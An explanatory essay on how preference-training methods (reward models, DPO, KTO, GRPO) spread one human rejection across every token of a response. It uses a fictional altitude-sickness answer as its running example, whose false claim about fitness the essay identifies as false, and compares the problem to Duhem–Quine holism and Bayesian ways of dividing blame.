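# Credit assignment when a human rejects a whole model response

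## What a rejection is and how training uses it

Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which parts or causes of an outcome to reinforce or penalize. It arises in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives scores, and shifts toward the actions that scored well. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, meet the problem late in their training. Developers first train a model to predict text, then train it to write responses that people approve of. In this later stage, people often give a whole response a single verdict or score, called a response-level label. A rejection is a negative label of this kind, and it doesn't indicate where or why the response failed. Training then has to turn that label into changes in hundreds of small choices of wording. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers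 on this problem from January 2024 to July 2026, starting from the observation that it is hard to tell from an outcome's score which word or step caused the outcome.

### A rejected answer about altitude

Suppose a traveler writes that she is flying from sea level to Cusco, Peru, next week, that she runs marathons, and that she wants to avoid altitude sickness. The model's response makes four factual claims:

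- Cusco lies at about 3,350 meters, high enough to make visitors ill.
- She should avoid alcohol for the first 48 hours.
- She should do only mild exercise for the first 48 hours.
- Her fitness will protect her.

The first three are sound and the last is false. Hackett and Shlim (2026) give the same elevation for Cusco in *High-Altitude Travel and Altitude Illness*, a chapter of the US government's travel health handbook. Unbound Medicine's *High-Altitude Travel & Altitude Illness* contains the advice on alcohol and exercise, and states that neither training nor physical fitness affects a traveler's risk.

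The response is also condescending and far too long. It opens by remarking that a little basic research would have answered the question, and it makes the false claim in the same tone, telling her that a marathon runner like her really needn't fret. It runs to about 700 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model produces one at a time), most of them on Inca history and what to pack. The false sentence takes up perhaps 25 of them. The traveler presses the thumbs-down button.

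Her rejection could have several targets:

- A passage. She knows that fitness doesn't help, and that one sentence cost the response her trust.
- An attribute, meaning a quality on which people can judge a response, such as accuracy, length or tone. She may have found the whole thing patronizing, or given up halfway through.
- The reading of the request. Perhaps she wanted to know whether to see a doctor about preventive medication, which Hackett and Shlim recommend discussing with travelers to high places, and the model took her to be asking about habits. A response can be correct in every sentence and still answer the wrong question.
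- Nothing in the text. Perhaps she believes that coca leaves prevent altitude sickness and marked the response down for leaving them out. A fact sheet from ISTM, the International Society of Travel Medicine, lists this as a popular belief and says that they don't. Or her thumb slipped.

Several of these together could also have caused the rejection, even if none was enough alone. The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem similarly argued that when an experiment contradicts a prediction, it shows that something is wrong in a group of assumptions, but not which assumption is at fault.

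### Forms of rejection

A thumbs-down is an absolute judgment, since the user rates one response without seeing another. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model, that added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the signals used in reinforcement learning. The company reasoned that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong," but the rating gives little indication of what.

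Developers can also train a small model to predict whether a user will press the button. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, report on chat characters that Meta runs on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained classifiers to estimate the probability of a particular reaction, including a thumbs-down, from a conversation and a response. They kept only the predictors for a thumbs-up and for continuing the conversation, and used those to help select training examples.

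Not every zero in such data is a rejection. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), another account of work on Meta's chatbot, describes a dataset of a million examples in which a response scores 1 if the user gave it a "Love" reaction and 0 if not. A response therefore scores 0 even when the user was satisfied with it but didn't leave a reaction.

A rater compares two responses to the same prompt and picks one, and the other enters the data as "rejected". This label is relative, since the rater may have thought both responses excellent or both bad. If the Cusco answer lost to a shorter, politer one that repeated the false claim about fitness, it counts as rejected for reasons unrelated to its one factual error. Developers know that such pairs can teach the wrong thing. Nie and colleagues filtered theirs by differences in length and emoji count so that the trained scorer would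 not rely on those features.

Users also reject a response by requesting another. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) worked with Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with fictional characters. One of their labeling schemes gives a response the label 0 if the user regenerated it and 1 otherwise. They assume that people regenerate responses that don't satisfy them and find the rest reasonable. Both assumptions are shaky, since someone may want a second version of a story they liked, and many people put up with a poor answer. But the scheme does make labels plentiful, with 50 million partial conversations in the dataset.

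Users sometimes reject a response without pressing a button. In a conversation from *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), a user asks for prompts for designing a phone wallpaper, receives a list, and sends the same request again with only the word "Best" added. The user is evidently dissatisfied, but the second message gives the model almost no information about why.

### The reward model

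People cannot judge every response that a training run generates, and a run may generate millions. Developers therefore train a reward model, a model that learns from human verdicts to score new responses. For comparisons the usual basis is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired contests. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the response that won, $y_l$ for the one that lost, and $r(x,y)$ for the score of a response. The probability that a rater picks $y_w$ is then

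$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance. A lead of one point gives the leader 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the collected comparisons, which widens the gap whenever the scores disagree with the rater.

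The output is a single number for the entire response, and only differences between scores matter. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. So comparisons show which Cusco answer ranks higher, but not whether either was good enough to send.

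The developer doesn't need pairs for buttons and regeneration requests, and can instead train an ordinary classifier to estimate the probability that the signal occurs. Training penalizes the classifier when it gave a low probability to what happened.

With a reward model in hand, the developer trains the language model to write responses that score well. The standard objective subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

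$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much their probabilities differ. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on this difference. Without the penalty, training could push the model toward kinds of text that were absent from the reward model's training data, where the scores are unreliable.

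### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution, and rearranging it expresses the score of any response through the probabilities of the best model for that score:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The awkward term $Z(x)$, a sum over all possible responses, depends only on the prompt. It therefore cancels when one subtracts the loser's score from the winner's, and the Bradley–Terry formula needs nothing except that difference. Substituting gives the loss for direct preference optimization, or DPO:

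$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Each update raises the log-probability of the winning response and lowers that of the losing response. A shared weight scales both changes. It is 0.5 at the start, when the model and its frozen copy are identical, and it shrinks as the model comes to rank the pair correctly. When the winner leads by two points on the implied score, the weight is 0.12.

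The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. So when the Cusco answer loses a comparison, training pushes down the log-probabilities of all 700 of its tokens with equal weight. But if both responses open with identical words, the upward and downward pushes on those words cancel exactly, and the penalty starts where the texts first differ.

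DPO needs a pair of responses, so it can't use a lone thumbs-down. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for single responses marked only "desirable" or "undesirable". It uses the same ratio between the trained model and the frozen copy, but compares it with a reference point that reflects how far the model has moved overall. Training pushes the ratio above that point for desirable responses and below it for undesirable ones, and two adjustable constants set how much each kind counts. As in DPO, training changes the probability of the whole response.

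### Group relative policy optimization

The uniform treatment of a response is easiest to see in a third method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used it to train a well-known reasoning model. Nie and colleagues started with a version of DPO for their chat characters and later adopted a variant of GRPO.

An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network alongside the model to estimate, token by token, how well the response is likely to turn out. That network is typically about as large as the model itself. It is also hard to make accurate at every token when the reward model scores only the last one. GRPO drops it. For each prompt the model writes a group of $G$ responses, each response gets a score $r_i$, and the average of the group serves as the yardstick:

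$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

$A_i$ is the advantage, which expresses how much better or worse a response scored than the average for its prompt, and which weights the training update. In the basic version every token of response $i$ gets this same $A_i$. (*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version that scores each step of a mathematical solution separately.)

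Suppose the model writes eight answers to the Cusco question. A person accepts two, which score 1, and rejects six, which score 0. In practice the scores usually come from a reward model, or from an automatic checker in mathematics, but ones and zeros keep the arithmetic short. The mean is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each accepted response therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each rejected one (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) derives formulas for these two weights for any share of accepted responses, and traces a harmful side effect to the uniform penalty on rejected responses.

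The 25 tokens of the false sentence about fitness each get −0.58, as do the other 675 tokens, including those in the sound advice about alcohol and the correct elevation. If one of the accepted answers also contained the false claim and nobody noticed, the claim's tokens get +1.73 there. These numbers are multipliers on the update, not changes in probability. Some versions of GRPO also divide by the length of the response, which changes the multiplier but keeps it the same for every token in a response.

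The penalty also depends on the company a response keeps:

| Accepted out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

The penalty for the Cusco answer depends on how the other seven answers in its group did, even when the reason for rejection is the same. It is seven times as large when all seven passed as when only one did. When all eight answers fail, the group produces no update.

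*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves an identity for the group's combined update. When scores are 0 or 1 and length corrections are ignored, the update is the average direction that would make the accepted responses more likely, minus the average direction that would make the rejected ones more likely, with the difference multiplied by the standard deviation of the scores. The pushes on opening wording that all eight answers share therefore cancel out (two of +1.73 against six of −0.58). A claim that appears only in the rejected answers gets a downward push from each of them.

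So a group of verdicts can carry information about where the fault lies that no single verdict has. That information is missing when two faults always occur in the same responses. If the same six answers contain both the false claim and the sneer about basic research, both faults are linked to the same scores, and we can't tell from those scores which one the raters minded.

### Location, attribute and generalization

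Three questions about a rejected response are easy to confuse: where in the text the fault lies, which attribute was at fault, and what the model will do differently in new cases. People confuse them because in everyday criticism a single remark often answers all three.

Knowing the location of a fault does not determine its attribute, or vice versa. Suppose the traveler had underlined the sentence about marathon runners. That sentence is both false and condescending, so she could have been objecting to either. If she had instead ticked a box marked "inaccurate", the label would not show which of the four claims she meant. Some attributes, such as excessive length, have no location because they belong to the whole response.

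Knowing which part of a response was at fault and why still does not determine how the model will behave after training. Suppose we knew that the response was rejected for its sentence on fitness, because that sentence was false. After training on the rejection, the model might stop telling people that fitness prevents altitude sickness. It might instead stop mentioning fitness, hedge every medical statement, or send all travelers to a doctor. Each of these changes would make the rejected sentence less likely, and the label does not determine which one occurs.

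A rejection can affect new cases even when the response has no faulty passage and no real defect. The traveler may have rejected the response because it left out coca leaves, for example. Training would still update the model, and the update could change how it answers the next person who writes about altitude.

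## The philosophical argument that a failed test does not say which assumption failed

A developer looking at the traveler's thumbs-down is much like a physicist whose experiment has gone wrong. Both know that something in a group is at fault, but not which part. Holism is the philosophical view that tests bear on groups of assumptions, never on one alone. Duhem gave the classic argument for it in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, a chapter of his 1906 book on the aims and structure of physics.

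### Duhem's argument

Suppose a physicist doubts a hypothesis and wants to refute it. The obvious method is to derive a prediction from the hypothesis, set up the experiment and see whether the prediction comes true. If it doesn't, the hypothesis must be false. Duhem grants that this looks as conclusive as a proof by contradiction in mathematics. His objection is that the hypothesis never yields the prediction by itself. The physicist also needs auxiliary assumptions, meaning background assumptions about such things as how the instruments work and what their readings mean. Write $H$ for the hypothesis, $A_1, \dots, A_n$ for the auxiliary assumptions and $O$ for the predicted observation. The argument then runs

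$$(H \land A_1 \land \dots \land A_n) \rightarrow O, \qquad \neg O, \qquad \text{therefore} \quad \neg H \lor \neg A_1 \lor \dots \lor \neg A_n.$$

If the assumptions together imply $O$, and $O$ doesn't happen, then at least one of them is false, but logic alone does not determine which.

Duhem's best-known example is an experiment on light that Léon Foucault carried out in 1850. Newton and his followers held that light consists of tiny particles, while their rivals held that it consists of waves. Both theories explain why light bends when it enters water, but they predict different speeds for it there. The index of refraction measures this bending and is about 1.33 for water. In Newton's system, the index is the speed of light in water divided by its speed in air, so light should travel a third faster in water. In the wave theory, it is the speed in air divided by the speed in water, so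 light should travel a quarter slower in water. Foucault compared the speeds with a rotating mirror and found that light is slower in water. François Arago, who had proposed the test, thought it settled the matter in favor of waves.

Duhem thought Arago had the logic wrong. The prediction that light would travel faster in water depended both on the idea of light particles and on assumptions about how water attracts and repels the particles passing through it. Foucault's result shows that the particle idea or at least one of those assumptions is wrong. Physicists could keep the particles and change the account of the forces, and Duhem believed they could have built a working theory that way if they had cared to.

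He compared the physicist to a doctor, who can't dissect the patient and has to infer where the illness is from symptoms that affect the whole body. A watchmaker, by contrast, can take a stopped watch apart and examine the wheels one at a time to find the broken one.

Duhem made this claim only about physics. A physiologist may believe that the front roots of the spinal nerves carry movement and the back roots carry sensation. The physiologist can test this by cutting a front root and checking whether part of the body loses movement but keeps feeling. Connecting that hypothesis to the observation takes very little theory, so the result is much simpler to interpret than that of a physics experiment.

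### Uranus and Mercury

Deciding what to blame is also a practical problem. In the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was not following the orbit they had calculated from Newton's laws. *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis* (Gillies, 1995) lists some of the auxiliary assumptions behind the calculation, such as that no force except gravity acts on the planets and that the sun is far heavier than any of them. Astronomers had also assumed that they knew how many planets there were, and John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier blamed that assumption. They worked out where an unknown planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune less than a degree from the predicted position.

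Mercury also departed from Newton's predictions. The point at which its orbit comes closest to the sun moves forward slightly faster than his theory allows. In 1898 Simon Newcomb put the excess at about 41 arcseconds per century, which is less than an eightieth of a degree. Le Verrier had already tried the approach that worked for Uranus and postulated another planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun, but nobody could find it. In 1915 Einstein proposed general relativity as a replacement for Newton's theory, and it gave an excess of 43 arcseconds, within Newcomb's margin of error.

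Le Verrier used the same method on two similar anomalies, and it worked only once. The size of the discrepancy also didn't show how large a change the theory needed. Gillies points out that an error as small as Mercury's would surely have seemed to call for a minor correction, but explaining it required a new theory of gravity.

### Good sense

Duhem imagined two physicists with the same failed prediction. One keeps the fundamental hypotheses and adds corrections until the theory fits, while the other rejects a fundamental hypothesis. Neither is being illogical, but one of them may still be unreasonable. Duhem called the judgment that lets people see this "good sense". *The Duhem Thesis* (Ariew, 1984) describes it as something like intuition, outside logic but not outside reason. For instance, Jean-Baptiste Biot repeatedly patched the particle theory of light while Augustin Fresnel devised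 experiments that favored waves. Biot gave up after Foucault's result. Duhem wrote that logic didn't force him to, but that holding out any longer would have shown a lack of good sense.

Physicists also need good sense to resist habit. In any period, they treat certain principles as beyond dispute and blame other assumptions when a test fails. This is usually wise, but Duhem warned against treating any principle as permanently beyond dispute. For thousands of years people were certain that light travels in straight lines, and even used light to define a straight line. Physicists eventually gave up the principle to explain diffraction, the spreading of light around edges.

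Good sense is hard to recognize in advance. Duhem admitted that it is vague and that both sides of a dispute tend to claim it. Gillies accepts the idea but thinks it only names the problem, since it doesn't explain why some intelligent people have good sense and others lack it. His example is Duhem himself, an outstanding logician who rejected atomism, Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism and relativity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives no more reason for hope, citing the cases of Uranus and Mercury. Later philosophers, including Michael Strevens, Elliott Sober and Deborah Mayo, have looked for more explicit ways to divide the blame among the assumptions.

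### Quine's wider claim

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended holism from physics to everything people believe. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) pictured human knowledge as a fabric that touches experience only along its edges. He later called it a web of belief. Ordinary statements about physical objects lie near the edge, and theoretical physics and logic lie further in. When experience conflicts with the web, people have to change something in it, but they have a lot of choice about what to change.

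One of Quine's examples is the belief that there are brick houses on Elm Street. Someone who walks down the street and sees none would normally drop the belief. She could instead keep it by deciding that she had taken a wrong turn or was hallucinating, or even by revising a law of logic. "Any statement can be held true come what may," Quine wrote, provided that we make drastic enough changes elsewhere. In practice, people prefer simple theories and changes that disturb their other beliefs as little as possible. This favors dropping the belief about brick houses, which affects almost nothing else, over revising a law of logic, which would unsettle nearly all her other beliefs.

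Gillies and Ariew both object to treating the "Duhem–Quine thesis" as a single claim, as philosophers often do. Duhem's claim covers hypotheses in physics, while Quine's covers every statement. They also disagree about how many statements are tested together. For Quine, every test is a test of the whole of science. Gillies sides with Duhem here, noting that Adams and Le Verrier relied on many assumptions when they calculated the orbit of Uranus, but not on the assumption that bees make honey from nectar. However, he thinks Duhem was wrong to apply his claim to all of physics, since some laws of physics can be refuted on their own. For example, if many observed positions of a planet did not lie on an ellipse, that would refute Kepler's law that planets move in ellipses.

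Ariew finds two separate claims in the combined thesis. The first is that no failed test can refute a single statement, because statements are connected. Duhem held something close to this, but only for physics, and he based it on physicists' use of instruments, whose readings have no meaning without a theory of the instrument. The second is that one can always save a chosen statement by adjusting others. Duhem never made this claim, and Quine later played it down, writing in a letter that the thesis as he had used it was "probably trivial".

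### Holist and contrastive underdetermination

Evidence underdetermines a belief when it isn't enough to settle whether to hold that belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two forms of this problem, which Duhem and Quine did not carefully separate. In holist underdetermination, a prediction based on a set of beliefs fails, and the failure doesn't show which belief to give up. In contrastive underdetermination, more than one theory fits the evidence, even if no prediction has failed. For example, someone who spent \$10 on apples at \$1 each and oranges at \$2 each could have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples.

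Foucault's experiment raises both problems. Even if every other assumption in Newton's optics was correct, so that the result refuted the claim that light consists of particles, it would not show what to put in that claim's place. Duhem argued that the result would still not prove that light is a wave, because light might be something nobody had thought of yet. After the experiment, Maxwell described light as an electrical disturbance.

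On most accounts of evidence, two theories can imply exactly the same observations and still get different amounts of support from them. Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, therefore rejects the last step of an argument that leads from one form to the other. The argument is that if physicists can repair a theory in many ways, then many repaired theories fit the observations, so the observations cannot decide between them.

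### Grünbaum's and Laudan's objections

In *The Duhemian Argument*, the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum attacked the claim that one can always save a hypothesis by revising auxiliary assumptions. He argued that the revised assumptions, together with the hypothesis, must imply the observed result. They must also be non-trivial, or the defender could just add the result to the list of assumptions. No general principle of logic guarantees that such a revision exists, so the defender has to produce one in each case.

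A defender can sometimes save a hypothesis by replacing another assumption used in the test. Duhem describes an experiment by Otto Wiener against Franz Neumann's hypothesis about the direction in which polarized light vibrates. The hypothesis seemed to imply a pattern of light and dark bands, and no such bands appeared. But Wiener had also assumed that brightness depends on the average kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré showed that Neumann's hypothesis agrees with the result if brightness depends on potential energy instead. The search for Vulcan was an attempt at the same kind of rescue, but astronomers never found the planet.

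Ariew thinks that Grünbaum's objection may work against Quine's stronger claim but does not apply to Duhem, who said only that a failed test is ambiguous. Millman (1990), in *Falsification and Grünbaum's Duhemian Theses*, agrees that the stronger claim is unreasonable and isn't Duhem's. But Millman also argues that Grünbaum's counterexample from geometry fails to show that an experiment can refute a single hypothesis.

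Larry Laudan complains more broadly, in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, that people defend a weak version of underdetermination and then draw conclusions from a strong one. He accepts that deductive logic does not identify which assumption is at fault after a failed prediction, but it doesn't follow that every choice is equally reasonable. Quine's remark that people can hold on to any statement is true but uninteresting if it means only that people can be stubborn. It matters only if such stubbornness is always rational, and Laudan finds no argument for that in Quine. Similarly, every theory may have at least one rival with equally good support, but this doesn't mean that all its rivals have equally good support, since a flat Earth would then be as well supported as a round one.

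A defender can always make a theory compatible with the evidence by deleting the auxiliary assumption that led to the failed prediction. But the theory then predicts less, and it loses the support of whatever else that assumption helped to explain.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a reply on Quine's behalf. Laudan can't take his principles of good reasoning for granted, because they are also part of the web of belief and people could revise them too. This is a serious point about the foundations of knowledge, but it matters much less to someone choosing between explanations for a thumbs-down, who has no reason to rewrite the rules of evidence. For that purpose, Laudan's moderate position seems right: a rejection alone doesn't identify the fault, but other evidence can make some explanations far better than others.

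### From failed tests to rejected responses

These philosophers were writing about scientific theories, and applying their argument to a rejected response takes some translation. In place of the hypothesis, put the claim that the response is acceptable. An acceptable response shouldn't draw a thumbs-down, but this prediction also needs auxiliary assumptions. For the Cusco answer, the group looks like this:

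- The response is acceptable as an answer to the question that the model took the traveler to be asking.
- That was the question she was asking.
- She judged the answer by the standard that the developer wants the model to meet.
- She read the answer and pressed the button she meant to press.

If all four statements are true, she should not reject the answer. She did reject it, so at least one is false, which leaves 15 possible combinations of true and false statements. The false sentence or the condescending tone would make the first statement false. A misread request would make the second false, her belief in coca leaves would make the third false, and a slipped thumb would make the fourth false.

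The claim that the response is acceptable itself combines several claims, including that the tone is civil, that the length is reasonable and that each of the four statements of fact is true. So a developer who somehow knew that the traveler had read carefully and judged well would still face Duhem's problem, because the rejection would not show which of these claims was false.

When a rater instead compares two responses, the hypothesis under test is that this response was at least as good as the other, because an acceptable response can lose to a better one. The auxiliary assumptions must then cover how the rater read both responses.

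Standard training methods treat all the auxiliary assumptions as settled. The formulas for direct preference optimization and group relative policy optimization have no term for a misread request or a rating entered by mistake. Whatever caused the rejection, the update counts it against the text of the response. Physicists also protect some of their assumptions this way, but they can reconsider them when too many corrections accumulate.

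Contrastive underdetermination appears once a developer has many verdicts. When the false claim and the sneer always occur in the same answers, every verdict fits both the theory that raters punish falsehood and the rival theory that they punish condescension.

The objections to Quine also apply here. A developer who wants to defend the Cusco answer can easily blame a single thumbs-down on the traveler's inattention. But suppose twenty travelers reject the answer, while twenty others accept a version without the sentence about fitness. The developer would then have to claim that twenty travelers made the same mistake, all on the same version, which is logically possible but too unlikely to believe.

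### Where the comparison breaks down

In Duhem's argument, the assumptions together strictly imply the prediction, but human verdicts are noisy. In the Bradley–Terry model, a response that scores one point higher than another still loses 27% of their comparisons, even if every assumption is true. A single rejection therefore makes it less likely that all the assumptions are true, but doesn't prove that any of them is false.

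A developer also has ways to find the fault that weren't available to Foucault. The simplest is to ask the rater. Duhem's doctor works from symptoms alone, but real doctors usually begin by asking where it hurts. Similarly, the traveler may well be able to say that the line about marathon runners annoyed her. Relying on her answer adds the auxiliary assumptions that she knows why she pressed the button and that she gives the reason that mattered most, not the one that was easiest to put into words.

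The developer can also change the response and try again, which is closer to the watchmaker's method. Nobody could rerun Foucault's experiment without the theory of refraction, but the developer can delete the sentence about fitness in a second. If the traveler would accept the response without that sentence, the sentence made the difference. Testing a ten-sentence response this way, removing a different sentence each time, takes only ten trials.

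The method can still miss a cause. If the false claim and the sneer were each enough to make her reject the answer, removing only one would change nothing, and the developer might wrongly conclude that neither mattered. There are 1,024 ways to keep or drop each of ten sentences, and in the worst case the developer would have to try a great many of them. A rater who has already seen the answer may also judge it differently the second time. Most feedback from users includes no such trials. The traveler, for example, saw only one answer before pressing the button.

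Duhem's physicist uses good sense to decide which assumption to blame and leaves the rest alone. The training update has no such step. In the earlier example, group relative policy optimization gave the sound advice about alcohol the same −0.58 as the false sentence about fitness. Le Verrier would have done the equivalent if he had responded to Uranus's unexpected orbit by becoming slightly less confident in Newton's laws, the number of planets and the telescope, all by the same amount. Giving every sentence the same penalty may do less harm over many responses, since sound advice also appears in accepted answers, where training reinforces it.

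One part of training does resemble Quine's preference for small changes. Training penalizes drift from the starting model, so among models with the same average score, the objective favors the one that has changed least. But Quine's thinker is reluctant to give up beliefs that many other beliefs depend on, whereas the penalty measures only how far the probabilities of different texts have shifted. It could therefore favor a model that stops mentioning fitness over one that gets the facts right, if dropping the topic takes a smaller shift.

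A rejected response may also have no faulty part. Duhem could be sure that at least one assumption in the group was false, because true assumptions can't imply a false prediction. But a response can be bad even when all its parts are good. Suppose the Cusco answer had seven paragraphs of 100 tokens each, all accurate, polite and relevant. The traveler would happily have read any four of them, but she rejects the answer because seven is too many. Since no single paragraph was faulty, neither asking her nor testing every possible variant would identify one to blame.

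One can restore Duhem's logic by adding the assumption that the parts make a good whole, and declaring that assumption false. This is correct, but it doesn't help a training method decide which tokens to penalize, because the false assumption isn't about any particular token.

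## How philosophers divide blame after a failed test

Duhem relied on good sense to decide which assumption to blame. Since the 1970s, philosophers have proposed several more explicit methods. Gershman (2019), writing about how people protect their beliefs from awkward evidence, calls dividing the blame a "credit assignment problem", the term used in machine learning. Dietrich and Honenberger (2018), in *Duhem's problem revisited*, survey the proposals and agree with Duhem that logic alone cannot divide the blame. Every solution they examine adds some information about the assumptions, such as how well supported each one was beforehand. A developer can use these solutions only if that information is available for rejected responses.

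### Dorling's Bayesian solution

Bayesians treat degrees of belief as probabilities. They start with a prior probability for each possibility, multiply it by the probability of the observation if that possibility were true, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. In 1979 the philosopher Jon Dorling applied this method to a dispute about the moon.

Astronomers had noticed that the moon seemed to be very slowly speeding up. Laplace calculated that Newton's theory implied an effect of the right size, and astronomers took this as a triumph for Newton. Then Adams, one of the two men who predicted Neptune, found a mistake in Laplace's calculation. With the mistake corrected, the theory no longer matched the observations. Astronomers kept their confidence in Newton and blamed an auxiliary assumption, that tidal friction was too weak to matter. (Tidal friction slows the earth's rotation,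 so the moon appears to speed up when astronomers use the earth as their clock.)

Dorling asked whether this was reasonable or merely stubborn. He gave Newton's theory a prior probability of 0.9 and the assumption that tides didn't matter 0.6, and treated the two as independent. Together, the theory and the assumption ruled out what astronomers saw. He judged the observation 50 times as probable if the tides mattered as it would be if they didn't and Newton's theory was wrong.

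| Newton's theory | Tides negligible | Prior | Relative probability of the observation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| True | False | 0.36 | 50 | 18 |
| False | True | 0.06 | 1 | 0.06 |
| False | False | 0.04 | 50 | 2 |

The products add up to 20.06. Newton's theory is true in the first two rows, so its new probability is 18/20.06, or 0.897, which is only slightly lower than before the failed prediction. The assumption about tides is true in the first and third rows, so its probability drops from 0.6 to 0.06/20.06, or 0.003.

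In *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, Dorling (1982) swaps the priors, so that the theory starts at 0.6 and the assumption about tides at 0.9. The theory ends at 0.56 and the assumption at 0.067, so the assumption still takes nearly all the blame even though it started out better supported. Dorling reports that, until he tried other figures, he had thought the assumption took the blame because it was the more doubtful of the two.

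The factor of 50 is responsible, because nearly all the serious rivals to Newton's theory also implied that the moon should not speed up. Dorling estimated that only about 2% of them, weighted by how plausible astronomers found them, would predict that it should, so giving up Newton's theory would have explained very little. His contrasting example is Marx, who predicted that workers' living standards would fall under capitalism. Most rival theories were compatible with rising standards, so blaming an auxiliary assumption could not do much to protect Marx's theory.

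### Strevens's formula

Michael Strevens objected in 2001 that this calculation mixes two effects. The moon's motion refuted the combination of Newton's theory and negligible tides. It was also direct evidence that the tides mattered, whether or not anyone was testing Newton's theory. An observation can bear on a hypothesis in ways unrelated to the refutation, but Duhem's problem concerns only the refutation.

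To isolate that part, Strevens updates on a single fact, that the hypothesis $h$ and the auxiliary assumption $a$ are not both true. The new probability of $h$ is

$$Q(h) = \frac{P(h)\,\big(1 - P(a \mid h)\big)}{1 - P(a \mid h)\,P(h)},$$

where $P(a \mid h)$ is the probability of $a$ if $h$ is true. The top line is the probability that $h$ is true and $a$ false. The bottom line is the probability that at least one of them is false.

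Take two parts of the Cusco answer, the advice about alcohol and the sentence about fitness. Suppose a developer who hasn't looked anything up thinks the first is sound with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.6, independently of each other. Suppose also that the traveler gives an all-success verdict, meaning one that is positive only if every part is acceptable. She rejects the answer. The chance that both parts were sound was 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, which leaves 0.46 for at least one fault. The new probabilities are

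$$Q(\text{alcohol}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.4}{0.46} \approx 0.78, \qquad Q(\text{fitness}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.1}{0.46} \approx 0.13.$$

The developer should still think the advice about alcohol is probably sound, but should now be fairly sure that the sentence about fitness is not, because most of the blame goes to the part that was already in doubt.

The refutation raises the chance of a fault from 0.1 to 0.22 for the alcohol advice and from 0.4 to 0.87 for the fitness sentence. Both chances grow by a factor of 1/0.46, or about 2.2. The formula always raises them by the same factor, because a fault in either part guarantees that the combination is false. The difference between the two parts therefore comes entirely from what the developer believed beforehand.

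The more parts a response has, the less a rejection counts against each one. If a response has ten sentences, each independently sound with probability 0.95, the chance of at least one fault is about 0.40. After a rejection, each sentence is still sound with probability 0.88. So the developer knows that something is wrong but still has good reason to trust any particular sentence.

Real verdicts are also noisier than this. Suppose travelers reject one in ten answers when both parts are sound, and eight in ten when at least one part is faulty. With the same priors, Bayes's theorem gives a probability of 0.81 that the alcohol advice is sound and 0.24 that the fitness sentence is, so both probabilities fall less than before.

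Strevens's formula and the calculation about the moon can disagree about which assumption to blame. In this table, each pair of numbers gives the theory first and the auxiliary assumption second:

| Before the test | After, from the refutation alone | After, including the factor of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6 | 0.78, 0.13 | 0.897, 0.003 |
| 0.6, 0.9 | 0.13, 0.78 | 0.56, 0.067 |
| 0.9, 0.99 | 0.08, 0.91 | 0.75, 0.165 |

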